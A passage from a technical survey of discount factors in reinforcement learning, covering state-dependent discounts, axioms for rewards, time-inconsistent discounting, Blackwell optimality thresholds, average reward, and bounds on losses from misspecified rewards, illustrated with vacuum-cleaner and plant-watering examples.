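Giving each action its own discount removes the conflict. The table gives one set of rewards and discounts from Pitis that reproduces every value above, next to the rewards that a constant γ of 0.9 would require.

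| Action | Reward | Discount | Reward if γ is always 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on the low path | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Walk on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Walk on the high path | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

With a constant discount and the rewards in the last column, the optimal policy is still to get down to the low path as fast as possible, and its value from each path is correct. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there is always exactly one reward function that makes the truly optimal policy optimal and gives the correct value for taking any action and then acting optimally.

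The errors affect the other policies. An agent might start training by always staying on the high path, then learn to jump once and stay on the middle path. If training ended there, the designers would see that its discounted return at γ = 0.9 had risen from −30 to −20, but its true value would have fallen from 50 to −2.

The example depends on having only three states. If the state also recorded how long the agent had walked on each path, the rewards could vary with time and make up for the constant γ. Bowling and colleagues use a similar device when the designer, not the agent, holds the preferences. The designer keeps track of the history and multiplies each reward by the discounts accumulated so far, and the agent adds up what it receives.

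### Dynamic consistency, and discounts above 1

Pitis derives the separate discounts from seven axioms. Four are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The most important of the other three is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent about to take action a to rank its plans for afterwards in the same order as it will once it has taken a.

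A discount follows from comparing the agent's utilities for its later plans before and after it takes a given action in a given state. Dynamic consistency requires both sets of utilities to rank all plans, and all lotteries over plans, in the same order. Two utility scales that rank every lottery the same way can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The constant is the reward for that action in that state, and the multiplier is its discount. The argument does not require the discount to be the same for every action.

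The multiplier also need not stay below 1. Another of Pitis's axioms, horizon continuity, requires only that, as n grows, the value of following one plan for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of following the first plan forever. The weight on rewards must therefore shrink toward zero in the long run, but it can increase at individual steps.

Suppose walking on the high path has a discount of 1.2, but the agent slips half the time and slides down to the middle path, from which it jumps straight to the low one for a value of 80. If U is the value of trying to stay on the high path, then

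U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent stays up only half the time, so the multiplier on U is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. An agent that never slipped would collect an infinite return, but the probability of that is zero.

Economists before Pitis ruled out discount factors above 1, because repeating such a step forever would give unlimited value. Pitis replies that preferences need not cover sequences that can't happen. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays e4 on every move. Bowling and colleagues' theorem, however, limits γ(t) to at most 1, so it doesn't cover the slippery path.

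Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive almost the same structure with a shorter argument. They rank lotteries over finite trajectories and add one axiom, memorylessness, under which the past never changes which of two possible futures is preferred. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier. Two stronger axioms give simpler utilities.

| Added to the four axioms | Utility of a trajectory |
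| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Any function of the whole trajectory |
| Memorylessness | Reward for the first step, plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest |
| Additivity | Plain sum of the rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | A number for the final state minus a number for the first state |

Additivity implies that an agent can optimise each part of a trajectory separately. Path-obliviousness suits tasks where only the outcome counts, such as chess or freestyle swimming, but not diving or gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

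No row of the table yields a constant γ below 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get one from the plain sum by giving every step the same extra chance of ending the interaction, as with the fragile vacuum cleaner, so this γ comes from the environment rather than the axioms.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a Markov reward can express over a given set of states. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

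One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. A plant-watering robot could face such a task. It observes only whether it is morning or evening, and each time it either waters the plant or leaves it alone. The plant needs water exactly once a day, so the robot should water it either every morning or every evening.

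Suppose some Markov reward ranked "mornings only" and "evenings only" above both watering twice a day and never watering. If "mornings only" weren't optimal, then by the policy improvement theorem, changing its action at one time of day would raise its return. But that change produces either watering twice or never watering, and both rank lower. So "mornings only" must be optimal, and by the same reasoning so must "evenings only". Both actions are then optimal at both times of day, so watering twice is optimal too, which contradicts the ranking.

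In Bowling and colleagues' terms, this goal violates temporal γ-indifference. Watering in the evening is better than not watering if the robot didn't water in the morning, and worse if it did. Whichever way the designer ranks the two evenings on their own, one of the two mornings reverses the ranking, but discounting only multiplies a preference by a number between 0 and 1, which can't reverse it. The designer can fix this by adding "already watered today" to the state. A reward for the first watering and a penalty for the second then express the goal.

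Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample concerns states that the agent never reaches. Policies that differ only in such states produce the same histories and the same return, so no reward can favour one over another. Bowling and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that policies are ranked only by their outcomes. This is reasonable for most tasks, but it leaves out goals about what an agent would have done in states it never reached, which could matter to a safety inspector.

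Other formalisms can express some of the goals that discounted rewards can't. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and determine, for every ordered pair, whether the first can express every policy ranking that the second can. With discounted Markov rewards, a tiny change to a policy can change its return only by a tiny amount. This rules out goals such as visiting a certain room at some point, however late. A robot that goes there with a probability of one in a million each day will almost surely get there eventually, while one that never goes there fails completely. Linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", can express this jump. But a formula in this logic is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't grade outcomes as rewards do. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both more expressive than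 all the others and easy to optimise with current methods.

### Time consistency

In all the representations so far, each step has its own discount, which is the same whether the agent considers that step a month ahead or a moment before. Discounting can also depend on how far away a step is when the agent decides, and then the agent may abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known example. It weights a reward by 1/(1 + κ × delay), where a larger κ means more impatience. Suppose κ is 0.2 per day, and the agent can choose between $100 on a given day and $110 one day later.

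| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | $110 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | tie |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

A month ahead, the agent plans to wait for the $110, but in the last five days it comes to prefer the $100. If it could foresee this, it would pay up to 99 cents today to bind itself to the original plan. With a constant γ per day, its preference does not reverse, because it prefers $110 if γ is above 0.909 and $100 if γ is below that, however far away the payments are.

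Lattimore and Hutter (2011), who use the same two sums in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write that many people choose as in the table. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, cite a laboratory finding that people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that the only time-consistent discounting that depends on delay alone is geometric, with a constant γ. Suppose a reward n steps away has weight w(n). One step later it is n−1 steps away and has weight w(n−1). The agent keeps the same ranking of all possible reward sequences only if every weight has grown by the same factor. So w(n−1)/w(n) must be the same for every n, which makes the weights proportional to γⁿ.

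Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose discounting may also change with age. Such an agent uses a new list of weights at every step, with one weight for each future date. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if each later list is a multiple of the first list over the dates still to come.

This allows more than geometric discounting. An agent may give full weight to every reward up to a fixed date and none to later ones. Or it may use power discounting, in which a reward at age t has weight t^(−β) for some β above 1. The agent then becomes more far-sighted as it ages. With β = 2, a reward ten steps away counts for 25% as much as an immediate one at age 10, and 83% as much at age 100. The agent's plans remain consistent because the relative weight of any two dates never changes. If the state includes a clock, this is a case of transition-dependent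 discounting.

An agent that changes its γ over time can reverse its own plans. Gan and colleagues give the example of a choice between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0 the agent uses γ = 0.95 and values the two at 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 1 it uses γ = 0.75 and values them at 56.3 and 46.4, so it switches to the smaller one. An agent that kept either γ throughout would not switch.

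An agent whose discounting is inconsistent over time can end up with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If the agent gives full weight to the current and next steps and none to later ones, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never claims the prize. An agent with γ = 0.9 claims it at the third step. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead also has a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in games because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, do little damage.

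Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) observed this kind of procrastination in simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent knew its environment and planned by tree search. At each step it could take an immediate reward of 4 or set out on a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. At one setting of hyperbolic discounting, its plan at every step was to take the small reward once more and then set out. After 200 steps it had never set out and had earned 792, compared with 33,000 for a far-sighted policy. They detected no inconsistent actions at the other hyperbolic settings they tried, or with geometric discounting at any γ.

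An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would want to depart from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a plan exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. The prize example has two: cashing in at odd steps, which earns 1/2, and cashing in at even steps, which earns 2/3. Gan and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given first action belongs to such a plan takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas planning with a constant γ takes polynomial time.

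### Objections to the axioms

These theorems support the reward hypothesis only if reasonable goals satisfy the axioms. People often violate the axioms in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from how people behave in pursuing it. That reply is less helpful when a program has to infer the goal from the behaviour, because the program may be wrong about how people discount.

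The philosophical objection to completeness is that some goods are not comparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) give the examples of happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Completeness allows a designer to be indifferent between two things, but that differs from having no ranking. If she were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, a slightly better breakfast would make her prefer breakfast, but for many such pairs a small improvement doesn't decide the choice. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility theory can do without completeness, and some safety researchers hope to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make it accept shutdown. A single reward can't represent such gaps, because it gives every policy a number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't reject rewards for this reason, but they ask designers to be aware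 of what they give up by using them.

At least some forms of risk aversion conflict with the independence axiom. A reward can express that a second million is worth less than the first, so that an agent maximising it turns down some gambles, but it can't express a dislike of uncertainty itself. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time. If the penalty is above 2, the second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward.

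Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their fifth axiom and propose adding the first reward to the state. A reward can then express the best policy, but not the whole ranking. With a variance penalty of 2, a certain total of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 have the same score, so the designer is indifferent between them. Independence requires her to stay indifferent if each option is replaced by a certain 1 with probability 50%. But the gamble then has a one in four chance of 2 and otherwise gives 1. Its average is 1.25 and its variance is 0.1875, so its score is 0.875, which is lower than the certain total's score of 1. Adding more information to the state cannot remove this violation, because the designer still ranks lotteries partly by their spread.

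A designer can combine several objectives in one reward by deciding how they trade off, for example how much lateness is worth a given saving in energy. This is harder when one objective is a limit, as when a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible per ride while keeping complaints to at most 1% of rides on average.

| Driving style | Earnings per ride | Complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 20 | 2% |
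| Normal | 14 | 1% |
| Slow | 10 | 0% |

The firm prefers normal driving to fast driving, which exceeds the limit. But if half of all rides are slow in any case, it prefers fast driving for the other half, because this earns 15 on average instead of 12 and stays within the limit. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar one for constrained MDPs, which are decision problems with such limits.

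The firm could try to replace the limit with a fine for each complaint. Under the limit, its best policy is an equal mix of fast and slow rides. That mix is optimal under a fine only if fast and slow rides score the same, which requires a fine of 500. Every mix of the two then scores 10, including fast driving all the time, so the reward no longer enforces the limit.

Bowling and colleagues answer that such objectives don't count as goals in their sense. This position has some merit, because under the firm's rule the harm done by one complaint depends on the number of complaints on other rides. But regulators and companies set limits on averages, and a designer who has to respect one needs either a method that handles the constraint separately or a reward that depends on the running total of complaints.

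## Proofs about how the optimal policy changes with the discount factor

For the vacuum cleaner, turbo mode is optimal at γ = 0.5 and quiet mode at γ = 0.9. Starting from a full battery, always using turbo mode is worth 2/(1−γ³) and always using quiet mode is worth 1/(1−γ), so quiet mode is better when 1 + γ + γ² > 2, which holds for every γ above 0.618. A robot with an effective horizon of ten days therefore behaves the same as one with a horizon of ten thousand days.

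In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. We now call such a policy Blackwell optimal.

### Finitely many switches

The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, like the two formulas above, because the policy's Bellman equations are linear in the values and have γ in their coefficients. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, so which policy has the higher value can change only finitely many times as γ varies. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal at each γ.

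The range of γ therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout. Dewanto and Gallagher credit this result to Richard Smallwood in 1966, and Pitera and Stettner (2026) give the same argument in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*. The vacuum cleaner example has two intervals. The fork with rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on the right has three, with left optimal in the outer two. The policy that is optimal in the last interval, which reaches up to 1, is the Blackwell optimal policy.

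Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bound how many times the set of optimal policies can change as the discount factor varies. From any one starting state, the ranking of two policies can reverse at most 2n + 1 times, where n is the number of states. Adding this up over all pairs of policies and all starting states gives a maximum of 21 different sets of optimal policies for the vacuum cleaner. It actually has three: turbo alone, both policies at the switching point, and quiet alone.

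*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), by Grand-Clément and Petrik, defines a threshold for the discount factor γ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This threshold can be higher than the point where the Blackwell optimal policy first becomes optimal. Suppose one path at a fork gives no reward, and the other gives rewards of −81, then 180, then −100. The second path's discounted return is −(9 − 10γ)², which is negative at every γ except 0.9, where it is zero. The first path is therefore optimal at every γ, but the two paths tie at 0.9 and a planner might pick the second, so the threshold is 0.9. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that a threshold below 1 exists in every finite MDP, so one run of an ordinary discounted planner with a high enough γ will find a Blackwell optimal policy.

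The proof needs an objective that is an expected sum. Pitera and Stettner consider agents whose objective also accounts for risk by giving extra weight to bad outcomes or to good ones. Discounting shrinks the later rewards, so attitudes to risk matter less as time passes, and the best policy may change from one step to the next. There are infinitely many such policies, so the counting argument fails. A weaker result still holds. If an agent permanently uses the rule that the discounted optimal policy uses at some given step, its policy is optimal for the long-run version of the objective once γ is high enough.

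### Average reward

The average reward of a policy, also called its gain, is the expected total over the first T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. Its relation to discounted value comes from a formula of Blackwell's:

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

Here g is the average reward and h(s), the bias, is the gain or loss in total reward from starting in state s. Always turbo has g = 2/3 and, from a full battery, h = 2/3, because the robot starts with the productive day of its cycle. At γ = 0.99 the first two terms give 67.33, and the exact value is 67.34.

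If we multiply the formula by 1−γ and let γ approach 1, only the average reward g remains. If two policies have different average rewards, the one with the higher average has the higher discounted return when γ is close enough to 1, because the difference between their average-reward terms grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) while the biases stay fixed. So a Blackwell optimal policy maximises average reward.

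A policy can maximise average reward without being Blackwell optimal. A robot that sits idle for a year and then cleans one room a day has the same average reward as one that starts today. Average reward ignores any finite stretch of time, which makes it a poor objective if a bad first year matters. In 1969 Arthur Veinott proposed breaking ties with a series of tests. The first keeps the policies with the highest average reward, the second keeps those among them with the highest bias, and later tests do the same with further quantities. A policy that passes every test is Blackwell optimal. With n states, n tests are enough. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a number proportional to √n is enough if transitions are deterministic and rewards are bounded integers.

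In some MDPs the average reward also depends on the starting state. If the robot can fall down a staircase and never get back up, its average reward may be lower when it starts at the bottom than when it starts at the top. The simpler results below assume that a policy's long-run behaviour is the same from every starting state.

### How close to 1 the threshold lies

Planning takes longer as γ rises, so it helps to know how high γ has to be. The proofs of recent bounds use the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which is near 0 when γ is near 1. The effective horizon is then 1 + 1/ρ. For the vacuum cleaner, the condition 1 + γ + γ² = 2 becomes

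ρ² + ρ − 1 = 0

A polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients can't have a positive root too close to 0. Suppose its coefficients are at most H in size and we have divided out any common factors of ρ, so its constant term is not zero and is therefore at least 1 in size. If ρ is positive but below 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in size, so they can't cancel the constant. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published this bound in 1837. For the vacuum cleaner, H is 1, so ρ at the threshold must be at least 1/2, which makes the horizon there at most 3 days; it is actually 2.6 days.

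In a larger problem we don't know which polynomial matters, but we can limit the size of its coefficients. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, did this for games in which two players with opposed interests control different states. An MDP is the case with one player. Allamigeon and colleagues improved the bound by showing that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. With n states, whole-number rewards of at most W in size, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, they prove that

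1/ρ at the threshold ≤ 4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 items. They also repaired some of the 2025 results, which relied on a published theorem about algebraic numbers that omitted a necessary condition.

Some small problems require very long horizons. One construction by Allamigeon and colleagues works like a gambling machine with six lamps. The agent can leave the machine alone or pay 1 to play. A play lights the first lamp with probability 1/10, each further lamp then lights with probability 1/10, and any failure resets the machine. Once all six are lit, the machine pays 1 per step forever. A play succeeds one time in a million, so playing is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about a million. The table gives the horizon at the threshold for this machine and for the vacuum cleaner.

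| | Bound of Gaubert and colleagues | Bound of Allamigeon and colleagues | Actual horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum cleaner (3 states) | 1,920 | 49 | 2.6 |
| Gambling machine (7 states) | 10²⁰ | 280 million | 1 million |

Each extra lamp multiplies the required horizon by ten. No general bound can avoid this growth, and Allamigeon and colleagues' bound has the same factor Mⁿ⁻¹ as their example. Whether the binomial factor is also necessary remains open.

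The problem is easier when transitions are deterministic. If rewards are also bounded by a fixed constant, the required horizon grows at most like exp(c√n log n) for some constant c. The worst known examples grow like exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), with a different constant c, and the gap between these bounds also remains open.

### Why the environment has to be known

These bounds require whole-number rewards and a known denominator for the probabilities. Allamigeon and colleagues note that no bound is possible without some such assumption. We can see why by changing the number of rooms the vacuum cleaner cleans on a turbo day from 2 to x. Quiet is then better when 1 + γ + γ² is greater than x.

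| Rooms per turbo day (x) | Blackwell optimal mode | Threshold | Effective horizon at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | quiet | 0.618 | 2.6 days |
| 2.99 | quiet | 0.9967 | 300 days |
| 2.9999 | quiet | 0.99997 | 30,000 days |
| 3 | turbo | 0 | 1 day |

As x approaches 3, the threshold rises towards 1, but at exactly 3 it drops to 0. Both modes then average one room a day, and turbo is better at every γ below 1 because its rooms come earlier. Near x = 3, an engineer who knows x only to within 0.01 can't tell whether the threshold is close to 1 or equal to 0.

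Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, cite this discontinuity as a difficulty for any method that has to learn the MDP from noisy data. They conclude that an agent can stop exploring and certify its policy as optimal, with any chosen level of confidence, only if exactly one policy solves the average-reward Bellman optimality equation. The vacuum cleaner with x = 3 does not meet this condition because both modes solve the equation. If the number of rooms varies from day to day, no finite amount of data can show that the average is exactly 3 and not slightly less.

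An agent can still find the right policy without ever being sure of it. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats policies as tied if their estimated average rewards are within a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate, and chooses the tied policy with the highest bias. With x = 3, the agent keeps treating the two modes as tied and picks turbo, which has the higher bias. With x = 2.99, the tolerance eventually falls below the difference in average reward, and the agent settles on quiet. The probability of a wrong recommendation goes to zero in both cases.

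Naik and colleagues conclude that raising γ is not a practical way to find the best long-run policy. The required γ depends on how long actions take to have effects in an environment the agent doesn't yet know, and learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximising average reward directly, which requires no choice of horizon. Algorithms for this have existed since the 1990s, including a version of Q-learning with a convergence guarantee.

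### Is discounted control an optimisation problem?

Naik and colleagues also claim, more radically, that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks "is not an optimization problem". They mean that the usual definition of optimality only partly orders policies and doesn't assign each one a single number to maximise. This matters for agents that use function approximation, which replaces the table of actions with a neural network or another compact formula.

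Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between day and night shifts, but its network can't tell them apart, so it has to use the same mode in both. Mode A cleans 3 rooms by day and none by night. Mode B cleans none by day and 4 by night. At γ = 0.5 the values are as follows.

| Mode | Value from a day shift | Value from a night shift | Average rooms per shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
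| B | 2.67 | 5.33 | 2 |

Mode A is better when the robot starts on a day shift and mode B when it starts on a night shift, so neither ranks above the other. No random mix of the two is best from both, because using A more often raises the value from day shifts and lowers it from night shifts. A robot that could tell the shifts apart would use A by day and B by night, which is best from both. This robot can't, so which policy is best depends on how much weight we give each starting state.

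A natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. Call this share d(s). Unlike the occupancy measure, it involves no discounting. Let X be the average of the policy's discounted values with these weights. To find X, we start from the ordinary Bellman equation for the policy,

V(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s) × V(s′)

then multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states. The left side becomes X. The rewards on the right add up to g, the average reward. The remaining term is γ times the average value of tomorrow's state. If today's state is distributed according to d, so is tomorrow's, because d describes the long run. The average value of tomorrow's state is therefore X again, and

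X = g + γX, so X = g/(1−γ)

In the example, the shares are one half each. Mode A has X = 3 and mode B has X = 4, which are their average rewards divided by 0.5. At any fixed γ, ranking policies by X gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, so the discount factor does not affect the ranking. Naik and colleagues add that this holds for any discounting scheme whose weights have a finite sum. It fails for hyperbolic discounting because the sum of the weights is infinite.

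Naik and colleagues warn against inferring from this that a discounted algorithm maximises average reward for every γ, and the original vacuum cleaner example at γ = 0.5 shows why.

| Policy | Full | Half full | Empty | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always quiet | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always turbo | 2.29 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

Turbo has a higher value from every state but a lower X, because a robot that uses turbo spends two thirds of its days without a full battery. Q-learning and similar methods choose turbo because they compare actions state by state, without accounting for how a policy also determines which states the agent will be in.

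One reply to Naik and colleagues is that a designer can fix a distribution of starting states and maximise the expected discounted return from there. Every policy then has a single value, and there is always a best policy among those the network can represent. Naik and colleagues accept that this is an objective but reject it for continuing tasks, because it gives undue importance to the start of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to those states. If the shift robot starts work on a day shift, mode A maximises this objective at γ = 0.5, although mode B cleans a third more rooms over the years. They raise a similar objection to any other fixed weighting, because someone has to supply it as extra information and it changes the task.

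Their answer is convincing when γ is only a setting of the algorithm. But the claim in their title is too strong, because they show that the fixed-start objective is often the wrong one without showing that no objective exists. If the owner is impatient, or if the robot has a constant risk of breaking down and being replaced by a new one that starts on a day shift, the owner wants to maximize the discounted return from the start. In episodic tasks the agent keeps returning to its starting states, so the objection doesn't apply.

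However, even an impatient owner may make inconsistent plans when the network is limited. With the same γ, she prefers mode A on the first day and mode B on the first night. A constant γ guarantees consistent plans when the agent can choose its action separately in each state. The shift robot can't do this, so its owner may want to change its mode every shift.

### Changing the reward instead of the discount factor

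An optimal policy depends on the reward and γ together, so a designer can often get the effect of a different γ by changing the reward. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make discounted agents maximise undiscounted totals. In its example, an agent in state 1 can wait or move to state 2, and either gives a reward of −1. In state 2 it can leave for a reward of −1, which ends the episode, or go back to state 1 for a reward of γ. The best discounted plan is to go back and forth forever, with rewards of −1, γ, −1, γ and so on. The undiscounted total of this plan falls without limit, while moving to state 2 and then leaving gives a total of −2.

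Yin and colleagues point out that this happens however close γ is to 1. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the theorem assumes a fixed reward, and the reward in the example changes with γ. If we fix the reward for going back at 0.99, leaving becomes optimal once γ exceeds about 0.997.

Yin and colleagues propose changing the value of the terminal state instead of raising γ. With γ = 0.99 and the reward for going back fixed at 0.99, a terminal value of 2 is enough to make the agent leave. This adds the same amount to the total of every episode that ends, so the ranking of those episodes by total stays the same. They also describe a way to adjust the rewards in recorded experience, which made several learning algorithms less sensitive to γ.

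Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Take any reward R that depends only on the state, any γ between 0 and 1, and any other discount factor γ* between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. Let V* be the optimal value function for R at γ. Then the reward

R′(s) = V*(s) − γ* × max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

has exactly the same optimal policies at γ* as R has at γ. The proof is short. If we move the last term to the other side, the formula becomes the Bellman optimality equation for R′ at γ*, with V* as its solution. That equation has only one solution, so V* is also the optimal value function for the new problem. In both problems the optimal actions are those that lead to the highest expected V*, since the positive factor γ or γ* in front of that expectation doesn't affect the comparison.

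We can check the formula on an agent with two states, a dock with reward 0 and a room with reward 1. From either state it can go to the other or stay. At γ = 0.5 the best policy is to go to the room and stay there, which gives V*(room) = 2 and V*(dock) = 1. For γ* = 0.9 the formula gives

- R′(room) = 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2
- R′(dock) = 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8

At γ* = 0.9, staying in the room is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, and starting from the dock is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. Both values and the policy are the same as before.

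The proof fails at γ* = 0 because the agent counts only the reward of its current state, which it can no longer change, so every policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues avoid this by defining the optimal policies at γ = 0 as those that remain optimal as γ shrinks towards 0. Such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the next state. Setting γ* = 0 in the formula makes R′ equal to V*, so this agent still chooses actions that were optimal in the original problem. But it may break ties between those actions, so the two sets of optimal policies need not be identical.

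The difficulty at 0 disappears if the reward can depend on the action as well. Let Q*(s, a) be the optimal action values for the original problem. The corresponding construction is

R′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ* × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

and at γ* = 0 it gives R′ = Q*. For the vacuum cleaner, we can use this to transfer the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 to lower discount factors.

| Situation | Original reward | R′ for γ* = 0.5 | R′ for γ* = 0 |
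| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full battery, quiet | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Full battery, turbo | 2 | 5.24 | 9.29 |
| Half-full battery | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Empty battery | 0 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

At both of these lower discount factors, the robot uses turbo with the original reward and quiet mode with R′. At γ* = 0 it compares only the immediate rewards, 10 and 9.29, but the 9.29 already accounts for the two days on the dock. Conversely, a suitable reward makes a robot with γ = 0.99 use turbo every time, as if its horizon were only two days.

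γ alone doesn't determine how far-sighted an agent's behaviour is. Turner and colleagues prove that if some reward makes a pattern of behaviour uniquely optimal at one discount factor between 0 and 1, then for every other discount factor in that range there is a reward that makes the same behaviour uniquely optimal. A low γ therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour that a higher γ could produce. It limits foresight only when the reward is held fixed, so anyone relying on a short horizon for safety has to examine the reward as well.

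The designer needs V* to compute R′, so someone must already have solved the long-horizon problem. A reward that only counts rooms contains no information about long-term effects, so at γ = 0 the robot is short-sighted. The robot can still act with foresight at γ = 0 if its reward comes from a source that predicts those effects, such as a person who considers them when approving or disapproving of each action.

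The transfer also preserves only the optimal policies and their values. Always using turbo is worth 7.38 under the original reward at γ = 0.9, but 9.19 under R′ at γ* = 0.5. Its shortfall from the optimum drops from 2.62 to 0.81, so a robot that hasn't finished learning could keep using turbo and appear much closer to optimal than it is under the original objective.

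## Proofs about optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

The changes to the reward in the previous section were deliberate and kept the optimal policy the same. Designers also get rewards wrong by accident, and these errors may change the optimal policy. How much harm an error does depends on where it is and, in some cases, on γ.

### A small error in every state

Suppose the specified reward is off by at most ε for every state and action. Under any fixed policy, the errors change the discounted return by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). We can use this twice to bound the loss of an agent whose policy is optimal for the specified reward.

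1. Take the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Its return under the specified reward is at most ε/(1−γ) lower than its true return.
2. Under the specified reward, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as that one.
3. The agent's true return is at most ε/(1−γ) lower than its specified return.

So the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) of true value, whatever state it starts from. No smaller bound holds in general. If one action has a true reward of 2ε per step and another has a true reward of 0, a specified reward of ε for both is within the allowed error. Both actions then look equally good to the agent, so it may always choose the second and lose the full 2ε/(1−γ).

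When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound allows a more patient agent to lose more, but not a larger share of the highest possible return. At ε = 0.01, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound from 0.2 to 2 and the highest possible return from 10 to 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that return in both cases. The bound for errors in an agent's value estimates, by contrast, does get worse relative to the highest possible return as γ rises.

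The premise that the proxy reward is never off by more than a constant is also doubtful. Laidlaw and colleagues note that some earlier work defines a reasonable proxy this way, but they find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy and true rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The agent's true return then depends on whether it goes to those states.

### How far apart two policies can drift

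The discount factor γ limits how much the state occupancies of two policies can differ. If both policies start in the same state, they share the first step, which has weight 1−γ in the occupancy measure. Only the remaining weight, γ, can differ, so the total variation distance between their state occupancies (the largest difference in the share they give to any set of states) is at most γ. At γ = 0 the distance is zero, so a wrong reward can affect what the agent does in its starting state but not its state occupancy.

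This limit hardly changes between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. The effect of patience is much larger for two policies that are nearly alike. Suppose two vacuum cleaners behave identically, except that one has a 1% chance each day of driving down a staircase that it can't climb back up. The discounted share of time it spends at the bottom is

0.01γ / (1 − γ + 0.01γ)

which is 8% at γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999.

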